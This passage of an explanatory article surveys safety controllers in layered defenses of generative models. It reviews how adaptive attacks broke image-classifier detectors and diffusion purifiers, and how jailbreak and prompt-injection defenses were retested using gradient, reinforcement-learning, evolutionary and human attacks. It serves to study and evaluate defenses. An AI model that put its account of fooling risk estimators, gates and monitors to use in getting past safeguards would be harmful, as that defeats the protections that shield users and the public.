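# Safety controllers as attack targets in layered defenses of generative models

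## Layered defenses and the controllers inside them

Generative models produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request, usually a written prompt. Some of this output can be dangerous or abusive, such as instructions for making a weapon or a sexual image of a real person. No single protection reliably stops such output, so developers combine several, a strategy called defense in depth. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers use this strategy to limit the damage when one safeguard fails.

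Many of these stacks now include a safety controller, an auxiliary component that estimates risk while the model is working on a request and determines which other protections apply, how strongly and when. Those protections, rather than the controller, often do the actual blocking.

### One request through four layers

Suppose a chatbot user asks how to purify a toxin but disguises the question as part of a story. Before the main model answers, a separate model called an input filter classifies the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an input filter they built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They listed categories of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the filter on those examples. They also trained it to block prompts that try to set up a code between user and model,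 because later checks could miss a coded answer.

If a prompt passes the filter, it goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. This training is the second layer. The tendency to refuse is in the same network weights that produce the answer, not in a separate component. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public account of the safety work on a family of three models, OpenAI trained refusals of harmful biological requests separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same inputs.

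The third layer of defense acts while the model is generating its answer. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run also produces activations, which are lists of numbers passed between the network's layers. A safeguard can therefore inspect a partial answer, or the activations behind it, before the user has seen the whole answer. According to OpenAI, classifiers monitor the activations in two of the GPT-5.6 models. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream of text to the user, and a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it resume.

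The last layer is the output filter, which checks the answer itself. The version that Sharma and colleagues built estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the stream once the estimate passes a threshold. Because it works token by token, it is not fully distinct from the third layer.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what the layers contribute by taking a sample of prompts that paid attackers had written against their system and replaying them with fewer or more protections in place. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input filter cut the figure to 2%, and using both filters cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the filters that even an unprotected model often gave them nothing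 useful. The figures are best used to compare the layers on this one batch of prompts.

Image services can place protections at the same four points, but generation works differently. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, commonly fifty. At each step the network predicts how much of the current picture is noise, and the software subtracts part of that prediction. To make the picture follow the prompt, the network predicts twice, once with the prompt and once without. The software then uses

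prediction without prompt + *s* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt),

where *s*, the guidance scale, sets how hard the prompt pulls. A safeguard can use the same arithmetic in reverse and push the picture away from an unsafe concept. Timing matters here. As Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, note from earlier research, the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps, and the later ones mainly fill in detail.

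### The parts of a controller

A controller has four parts. The risk estimator turns a prompt, an internal state or an output into a risk score. The decision rule converts that score into a choice, and is called a gate when it determines whether a request reaches a further check. The scheduler sets when protection starts, how strong it is at each step and when it stops. The fourth part is the intervention the controller triggers, which may be a second check, a correction to the image or a change to the next token.

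In the GPT-5.6 example, the activation classifier is the risk estimator, its trigger is the gate, the pause and resumption of the stream are the schedule, and the separate check is the intervention. Yu and Moon built a controller that varies the strength of its intervention. Over the first ten of fifty steps, it measures how closely the prompt's pull on the image aligns with that of each unsafe concept on a list, averages the results for each concept, and keeps the highest average. That score scales the push away from the unsafe concepts, which weakens in the later steps because strong guidance there would leave visible artifacts.

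In many image safeguards, one fixed description of unsafe content specifies what to avoid, signals whether it is present, shapes the correction and determines how long the correction lasts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues for separating these jobs. A single description works when the unsafe element is plain, but less well when a picture mixes harmful and harmless elements. The paper proposes recomputing the type of correction, its strength and its release time at every step, based on the current state of generation.

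A plain filter, by contrast, has two outputs, allow and block. Whether a classifier is a filter or part of a controller depends more on how its score is used than on the model itself. It is a filter if its score stops the text, and part of a controller if its score selects which conversations a slower, more accurate classifier sees. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender that falls between the two. The defender blocks the clearest violations, and for everything else it writes a short risk report and places it before the user's prompt, so that the main model answers with the warning in its context.

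A controller also differs from the underlying safeguard, which is the protection that remains when the controller does nothing. *Decoupled Safety Control* runs on top of older image safeguards, and if none of its corrections meets its conditions at a given step, the older method handles that step. On one set of adversarial prompts for nudity, attacks succeeded 48.1% of the time against one older method alone and 8.9% of the time with the controller added. The controller therefore stopped most of the attacks that the older method missed, and that protection would be lost if it failed to act. In a text system that sends only suspicious conversations to a strong classifier, the underlying safeguard for all other conversations is mainly the model's own training to refuse.

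### Why designers add them

Thorough checking takes a lot of computing power. The two filters of Sharma and colleagues increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a slower check, in which a model reasons through a written policy before it classifies, and reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select what the reasoning model reviews.

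Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, show how much computation such selection can save. They first replaced Anthropic's input and output filters with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but needed 50% more computing power. They then put a linear probe in front of a classifier of this kind. A probe is a weighted sum of activations that the main model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier behind it, and the whole system needed roughly one fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier. A chain in which a light first check decides which requests a more demanding one examines is called a cascade.

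Besides costing money, strong intervention on every request spoils harmless outputs, as tests in image generation show. Yu and Moon tested an established guidance method at its maximum setting, and it reduced the share of unsafe images on one benchmark from 25.2% to 10.0%. On ordinary prompts, however, it raised a standard measure of distance from real photographs, on which lower is better, from 19.4 to 33.9. Because their own controller intervened strongly only where its score was high, it kept nearly all the image quality and gave up only a little safety on that benchmark, with a distance of 20.8 and 11.2% unsafe images.

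*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes an equivalent method for text, which changes the model's tokens only when an estimate of the answer's eventual safety falls below a threshold. The paper proves a limit on how often the method will interfere with answers that would have been safe anyway. The proof does not bound the number of harmful answers that get through.

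OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of the GPT-6 Astra model, warns that extra safety checks can also slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A controller is meant to limit those checks to the requests that seem to need them, so its usefulness depends on the accuracy of its estimate.

### The terms of attack and measurement

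A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get harmful help from a model trained to refuse it. A universal jailbreak works across most forbidden requests in a subject, so an attacker can reuse it from one question to the next. Prompt injection tries to make a model follow lower-authority instructions instead of higher-authority ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a user tries to override developer or system instructions, from indirect injection, in which instructions in a web page or other outside material divert the model from the user's task.

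Any claim that a defense withstands attack assumes a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In Xu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants unsafe content, can write any prompt and sees the final response, but has no access to the model's weights, its internal states or the defender's parameters. This is black-box access, in which the attacker can only query the system. White-box access means full knowledge of the system's parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls white-box assumptions very strong but justifies them as a test against the worst case. It calls everything in between gray-box access, which outside testers often have. For example, OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute see the safety classifiers' verdicts in real time, which an ordinary attacker could not do.

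The number of attempts an attacker can make matters as much as the attacker's access. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore reports some results for GPT-6 Astra as a function of the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted harmful goals that the attacker achieves, as judged by a stated criterion. The rate can vary considerably with the criterion. Sharma and colleagues gave attackers ten forbidden questions and received 113 reports of attempted jailbreaks. Nine reports contained successful answers to more than six questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's, but none contained more than five when answers had to match the unprotected model's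 detail.

The counterpart is the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a defense wrongly blocks. A threshold trades one rate against the other. For example, a hypothetical filter gives every request a risk score between 0 and 1 and is tested on 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests. Every attack it lets through is assumed to succeed.

| Block at or above | Attacks let through | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | Benign refusal rate |
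|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 40% | 5 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3% | 1,500 | 15% |

Every row uses the same filter with a different cutoff. Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, even the cutoff in the middle row could block many more ordinary users than attackers.

Real systems have fallen at both ends of such a table. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to attackers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's public site, far too much for a product. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Part of that improvement came from better training data rather than a change of cutoff. However, the paid attackers had worked on the strict prototype, and the evidence for the later version came from automated tests.

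Designers have to choose these cutoffs using examples they already have. Cunningham and colleagues set several of theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs, and they set the first check of an early cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal data. The resulting error rates describe those examples, but an attacker can search for others. Every input to a risk estimator, whether a prompt, activations or a partly generated image, depends in part on what the attacker typed. When a filter misjudges a request, one layer fails, but a controller misled by an attacker may also leave a stronger check unused, or apply a correction too weakly or too late.

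## Adaptive attacks and the failure of image-classifier defenses

Much of what researchers know about testing defenses comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. An attacker takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes it misclassify the picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Most studies limit the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is a change of 8 to each color value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right when nobody attacks, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker works within the limit.

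From 2017 onward, researchers repeatedly retested published defenses and usually found far lower robust accuracy than originally reported. Several of these defenses had a second network that judged the image or altered it before classification, much as a risk estimator and its intervention do in a generative system.

### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. The order matters because designers often repair a defense after seeing it fail. The attack that exposed the old version then no longer counts as adaptive, and a fair test needs a new attack on the repaired version. Athalye and colleagues compare this new attack to the test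 data on which researchers evaluate a finished model.

Weaker tests skip some of this work. A static attack set is a collection of inputs gathered earlier, so it shows only whether the defense stops those inputs. In a transferred attack, the tester computes adversarial examples on a different model, often the same classifier without its defense, and feeds them to the defended one. A tester can also run a generic optimizer unchanged, such as AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. AutoAttack searches against the defended model itself, but its designers chose its settings for classifiers that do not change during inference. Any of these tools can be part of an adaptive attack if the tester selects and tunes it to suit the defense.

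A tester wants to know the adversarial risk, which Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, write in essence as

adversarial risk = E [ max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ],

with the maximum over all changes *δ* whose size stays within the limit *ε*. Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. The maximum picks the most damaging allowed change for each picture, and E averages the result over pictures. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate under the best possible attack, and robust accuracy is one minus that rate.

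For a large network, testers usually cannot compute the maximum, so they search for a damaging *δ*. The one they find does at most as much damage as the true worst case, so the measured risk is a lower bound and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. Sampling noise aside, a search that misses successful attacks makes the defense look stronger than it is. A reader who sees a robust accuracy of 60% cannot tell from that number alone whether 60% of pictures withstand attack or the tester searched badly.

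The position of the maximum inside the average also determines how to combine several attacks. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on three pictures:

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack for this picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong answer | right answer | wrong answer |
| 2 | right answer | wrong answer | wrong answer |
| 3 | right answer | right answer | right answer |
| Robust accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |

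Reporting only the attack that is stronger on average would give an accuracy of 67%, but an attacker who has both methods succeeds on two pictures out of three, which leaves an accuracy of 33%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each picture before averaging.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 many defenders had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know that a detector existed, one who knew its type but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. Every detector failed against the fully informed attacker. Even against the attacker who did not know about the detector, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers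 believed, because the original tests had used weak attacks.

Two of the detectors were neural networks trained on adversarial pictures of handwritten digits, and they caught about 98% of new ones from an uninformed attacker. To test an informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into a single function with one extra category, "adversarial", and ran an ordinary attack on it. The attack succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion than against a classifier with no detector. The detectors had learned to recognize the output of an attack not designed to evade them. Across the study, the least effective schemes were those that added a second neural network, or extra layers, to detect the attack.

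The detector that resisted attack best ran the classifier 30 times with different neurons randomly switched off and flagged a picture if the answers differed. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with the method that had defeated the other networks, it still caught 60% of the adversarial pictures. They then found that their objective gave the optimizer a poorly scaled signal, replaced it with one that rewarded the same wrong answer across many random versions of the network, and succeeded 98% of the time. The defense did help, since the attack now needed about five times the distortion on CIFAR-10, but people still could not see the change.

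An attacker who knew the type of defense but not the detector's parameters, which real attackers may rarely know, could train a similar model and build the attack on that. Against the randomized detector on handwritten digits, images made this way worked 90% of the time.

### Obfuscated gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel so that the loss rises fastest. A defense can make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated when the defense's design necessarily makes them useless. They examined all nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers circumvented six of these fully and the seventh partly, under the threat model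 each defense's designers had chosen.

Shattered gradients arise when a defense includes a step with no usable derivative. One defense replaced each color value with a string of ones and zeros. A tiny change in color usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the defense normally to get its answer and substituted a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. They named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It reduced the classifier's robust accuracy to zero, from 50% under the designers' own attack.

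Randomized defenses produce stochastic gradients. One such defense resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, so a gradient from one random draw was unreliable for the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging gradients over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The defense's designers had dismissed an attack over a wide range of random draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten of ten trials.

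Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defense repeatedly feeds a network's output into another evaluation, because they shrink or grow at every step. PixelDefend used a generative model to move each picture toward more probable pictures before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and thought that an attack through the whole process was impractical. BPDA avoided the long chain of derivatives and reduced the accuracy to 9%. Defense-GAN, the one defense that was only partly broken, worked in a similar way and kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

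Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that an attack's search for adversarial examples is broken. The first is that a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The others are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, that random guessing finds adversarial examples a gradient-based search missed, that allowing larger changes brings no more successes, and that an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

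Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these five signs of gradient obfuscation as proof of real robustness, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. The defense it studies adds noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. Under an ordinary iterative attack, one network was 65.4% accurate without the noise and 70.3% accurate with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 noise samples, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.7%, below that of the network without noise.

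### Adaptive tests that fell short

The criticism led more defense papers to include adaptive attacks. Almost none did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they had selected from three leading conferences. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. However, they chose them before knowing the outcomes, and the designers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, while those of the thirteenth did not reply.

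Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers, in their own adaptive tests, had rerun an attack that broke an earlier defense with little thought about the new one. Others had optimized the wrong quantity. An attack needs a loss that rises only when the attacker gets closer to success, but several tests used losses for which even a perfect optimizer could return an image that did not fool the classifier, so more computing power would not have helped.

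Some of the original attacks were also too elaborate. A complicated defense often depends on one or two of its parts, and attacking those parts can be simpler and more effective than dealing with every part separately. One effective attack on defenses that detected adversarial examples made an image's activations match those of an ordinary image from another category. This result is relevant to any safety controller that reads activations, because normal activations are then no evidence that the input is harmless.

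Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break any of the thirteen defenses. But no single strategy would have worked against all of them, and they concluded that an attacker has to tailor the attack to each defense by hand. A defense can therefore pass a test that its designers sincerely consider adaptive and still be broken by someone who spends more time thinking about it.

### Defenses that adjust themselves during inference

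The defenses that Croce and colleagues tested in 2022 come closest to today's safety controllers. These defenses ran an optimization for each picture as it arrived, altering either the picture or the classifier's parameters or activations, whereas an ordinary classifier applies the same fixed computation to every input. Seven of the nine used an auxiliary network to guide the adjustment. In controller terms, that network acts as a risk estimator, the number and size of the optimization steps form a schedule, and the altered picture or activations are the intervention.

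All nine defenses were less robust than first reported. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as first reported and as Croce and colleagues measured it, along with the robust accuracy of the underlying classifier alone.

| What the defense adjusts | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, through a layer designed for stability | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
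| Activations, by closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Picture, to weaken fragile predictions | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Picture, to raise the classifier's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Picture, to make predictions consistent | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Picture, guided by a jointly trained discriminator | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Picture, guided by a separate discriminator | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
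| Picture, to restore its natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Picture, by adding noise and removing it | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The closed-loop row uses a smaller limit, 2 steps out of 255. Its 34.5% comes from the evaluators' attempt to reproduce the original test, for which the designers had reported 50%.

Five of the nine defenses ran on a classifier that was already robust. None of the five improved it, and four made it weaker. Three of those losses were two percentage points or less, and for one of the three, the evaluators had to process images in smaller batches than the designers did, which may have hurt the defense. It is therefore safer to conclude that these three brought no benefit than that they did harm. The separate discriminator lowered its classifier's robustness by 5.5 percentage points, which is stronger evidence of harm. Among the defenses built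 on weak classifiers, adding and removing noise substantially raised robustness, from zero to 33.7%, but took 176 times the inference time.

Closed-loop control was the defense whose design most resembled a controller. As an image passed through the network, the defense compared each layer's activations with a simplified reconstruction of them and added small offsets to bring the two closer. Its designers had argued that nobody could attack it adaptively, because the attacker would have to push the offsets to zero and could not compute gradients through the whole optimization. Croce and colleagues rejected both arguments. The attacker only needs a wrong answer, even with the offsets in place, and an approximate gradient was enough to produce one. They let the defense choose its offsets, held those fixed, and computed the gradient of the final pass. This attack lowered accuracy from 34.5%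 to 9.5%, and a stronger optimizer lowered it to 5.6%.

One defense repeatedly adjusted the image until the classifier gave the same answer for two altered copies of it. The evaluators averaged gradients over the intermediate images, which pushed all of them toward a wrong answer instead of only the final one. Accuracy fell from 51.02% to 3.7%.

The separate discriminator estimated how likely it was that someone had tampered with a picture. Its designers had tried attacking the classifier and discriminator together, but this did no better than an attack that ignored the discriminator. That should have been a warning, since an attacker who knows more ought to do at least as well. When Croce and colleagues attacked the complete procedure directly, accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% under attacks transferred from the classifier alone.

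A software default inflated two of the reported figures. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image. Designers who ran it on an already robust classifier and used the output to test their own defense were therefore testing largely on clean images.

### Why iteration and randomness hinder the tester more than the attacker

If a defense runs 40 optimization steps before each classification, a tester must trace the gradient back through all 40. This takes a lot of memory, and the gradient may vanish on the way. Each trial also takes more computing time, so a team with a fixed budget can run fewer trials. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion-based purifier used roughly 2,000 GPU-hours for one experiment on 100 images, and the team ran no more experiments of that kind.

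Attackers face some of the same difficulties, but their task is easier. To support a claim of robustness, a tester has to make it credible that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does, and it need not involve exact gradients. For example, the defense that raised the classifier's confidence did not change its answers, so it could not have made any picture harder to misclassify. It only interfered with attacks that relied on confidence scores. A search that used only the final label reduced the defense's accuracy from 79.2% to 66.6%, the same figure as for the classifier alone.

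Athalye and colleagues go further and argue that increasing the time an attack takes from one second to ten does not make a defense more robust. A threat model can reasonably limit an attacker's resources, but that limit should reflect the resources of real attackers rather than those of the test team.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same picture again and again. Because small chances of success add up over independent attempts, a randomized classifier that usually gets the picture right will probably fail eventually. A deterministic version, which uses the same noise every time, has the same expected accuracy on a single try, but resubmitting the picture doesn't help the attacker because the result never changes.

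Lucas and colleagues also tested whether the randomness had produced the robustness. They attacked three randomized defenses, both as designed and with the noise fixed. Two were about as robust without randomness. The third, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model to clean images, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. With only three patterns in rotation, it matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection came from the cleaning step. Since later tests put DiffPure far below 88%, part of the gap is probably because random defenses are harder to attack than fixed ones.

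### What happened to diffusion-based purification

DiffPure and similar defenses add noise to an image to mask the attacker's small changes, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. This process is random and takes many steps, and the defenses' measured robustness has fallen with nearly every improvement in testing.

Computing an exact gradient through the full purification process took more memory than was practical, so many early tests used BPDA and treated the purifier as if it did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is fair for simple filters such as blurring or compression, which hardly alter a clean picture. But diffusion purifiers change even clean pictures considerably, so the approximate gradient points the wrong way.

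Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a shortened version of the purification process, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.4%, measured with the gradient method its designers had used, to 46.8%. A related purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. Unmodified AutoAttack would have left DiffPure at 63.6%, missing much of the weakness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate re-estimate of 45.8%. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient, and reports that its own attack stopped improving with more iterations or more noise samples.

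The figure was still too high, because many testers had purified each finished adversarial picture only once before recording whether the classifier got it right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that a single run underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same picture. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) used repeated runs and corrected gradient errors they had found in earlier attack software. They measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 17.2% when one misclassification in ten runs counted as a failure. It was 39.5% when the classifier took a majority vote over the ten runs, which is a fairer test of what a careful defender could deploy.

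Kassis and colleagues then used a different kind of perturbation, which spreads smooth changes across neighboring pixels and is limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a cap on each color value. Purification noise hides such changes poorly. Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The attack shows that the designers' claims covered only some of the changes a person would fail to notice. It does not directly contradict those claims, because they applied only within a limit that the attack exceeds.

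Kassis and colleagues also prove, for more than one purifier, that an attack that follows accurate gradients through the purifier in effect steers it into producing the misleading picture. This is possible because the diffusion model is itself a trained network whose behavior depends on its input. Designers had assumed that it would pull any picture back toward natural ones. MimicDiffusion, a newer design, seemed to avoid the problem by building each picture from pure noise and using the original only as guidance. Its reported accuracy of 92.7% rested on software that by default did not compute gradients through the guidance. With correct gradients, an attack that controlled only the guidance reduced accuracy to 25.8% under majority vote, and to 2.7% when a single error in 128 runs counted as a failure.

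Some recent purifiers set their own strength, which makes them even more like a safety controller. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the amount of noise for each picture using a score that estimates how far the picture departs from clean ones. One of its adaptive tests uses BPDA and treats purification as doing nothing. This test cannot exploit how changes to the picture alter the score and therefore the noise level, so surviving it is weak evidence that the estimator resists manipulation.

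At least one new purifier has not been broken. *TARO* (2026) confirms that standard diffusion purifiers drop to 0.0% under the smooth attack and reports that its own method stays substantially more robust. The designers ran this test themselves, on 64 images. Given how poorly earlier figures held up, an attack by another team would be much better evidence.

### The defenses that held

Two of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 kept their claimed robustness under attack, and both used adversarial training. During training, the developer attacks the current network and updates its weights so that it classifies the resulting adversarial examples correctly. The aim is to find the weights that minimize the adversarial risk given earlier. Attackers can still use the network's gradients to search for adversarial examples, but they succeed less often. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy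 on CIFAR-10 for the version by Aleksander Madry and his coauthors and could not disprove the robustness claimed for it.

The best results have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard, published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3% at the usual limit, which allows changes of at most 8 steps in 255. Even with this small data set and limit, the model misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures under attack. On ImageNet, the average robust accuracy is 46.7% at half that limit. These figures come from AutoAttack, so they are also upper bounds, although AutoAttack suits adversarially trained models far better than it suits purifiers.

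Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 gets 99.5% right, about six points more than the most robust model. Part of that difference comes from better network designs, so Bunzel also compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. In these comparisons, the robust models average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

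The main limitation of adversarial training is that it protects against the kind of change the developer trained on but can fail against others. Kassis and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier kept 0.78% accuracy under the smooth attack that defeated DiffPure. The attack used in training also has to be strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that several new defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained against an attack that the new defense had already severely weakened.

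In certified smoothing, the defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, the defender can prove that no change to the picture below a certain size would overturn it, apart from a small chance of statistical error. The proof covers every possible attack within that size, including those developed later. Kassis and colleagues note that certificates for diffusion-based purification hold only for small changes and need thousands of noisy samples per picture. A change can exceed the certified size and still be invisible. What a certificate could justify for a generative system is a separate question, because a person writing a prompt does not have to keep it close to a harmless one.

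Deployed products are still vulnerable to adversarial images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) tested six commercial vision-language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers had no access to the models' weights, so they perturbed images to fool public models and then used those images on the commercial ones. The techniques were basic and had been known for over a decade. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

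## The same test applied to language-model defenses

Attacks on image classifiers are limited by the size of the allowed change and succeed when the classifier outputs a wrong category, but attacks on language models have no such clear limit or measure of success. In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers moved from images to language before solving the simpler image problems, and that the language problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

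### What changes when the input is text

Any string of words is a permissible attack on a language model. This makes defenses hard to compare, because there is no standard limit at which to test them. It also permits trivial attacks, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

Searching for an attack is also harder because text is discrete, so a word can't be shifted slightly along the gradient as a pixel can. The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens and then runs the model to see which help. Tuning a suffix of only 20 tokens takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025), and the result is usually gibberish. Rando and colleagues observed that people still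 found worse failures than algorithms did, often by giving the model a persona or building up a request over a conversation. These methods depend on meaning, which is hard to express as a loss function.

Some automated attacks don't use gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* combined a prompt template, sometimes adapted to the target, with random changes to a suffix. It reached 100% success on a dozen models, as judged by GPT-4, but no single attack suited every model. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues that jailbreak research still has no equivalent of AutoAttack, so it proposes a general-purpose attack.

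It is harder to judge whether an attack on a language model worked than to check whether a classifier gave the wrong label. Someone has to decide whether the model's answer would help a person do harm, and people without expertise often cannot do this reliably. Results are also difficult to reproduce when a company changes its model without notice, because a second team may be testing a different system.

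### Twelve defenses retested

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions retested twelve published defenses. Their paper appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the team tested these mainly on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Most were meant to stop prompt injection, and the team tested these mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model acting as an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar and encounters an attacker's instructions in the material it reads.

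The team considered three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and black-box with only the finished text. Each attack repeatedly proposed candidates, scored them, and used the best ones to write new candidates. The team ran this loop in four ways and, for each defense, chose the methods it thought most likely to work.

- **Gradient search** was a version of GCG. The team considered it unreliable and used it on only one defense.
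- **Reinforcement learning** trained a language model to attack. The model wrote a candidate, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions per test case and updated the attacker's weights to favor what had scored well.
- **Evolutionary search** kept a pool of candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising ones, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.
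- **Human attackers**, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

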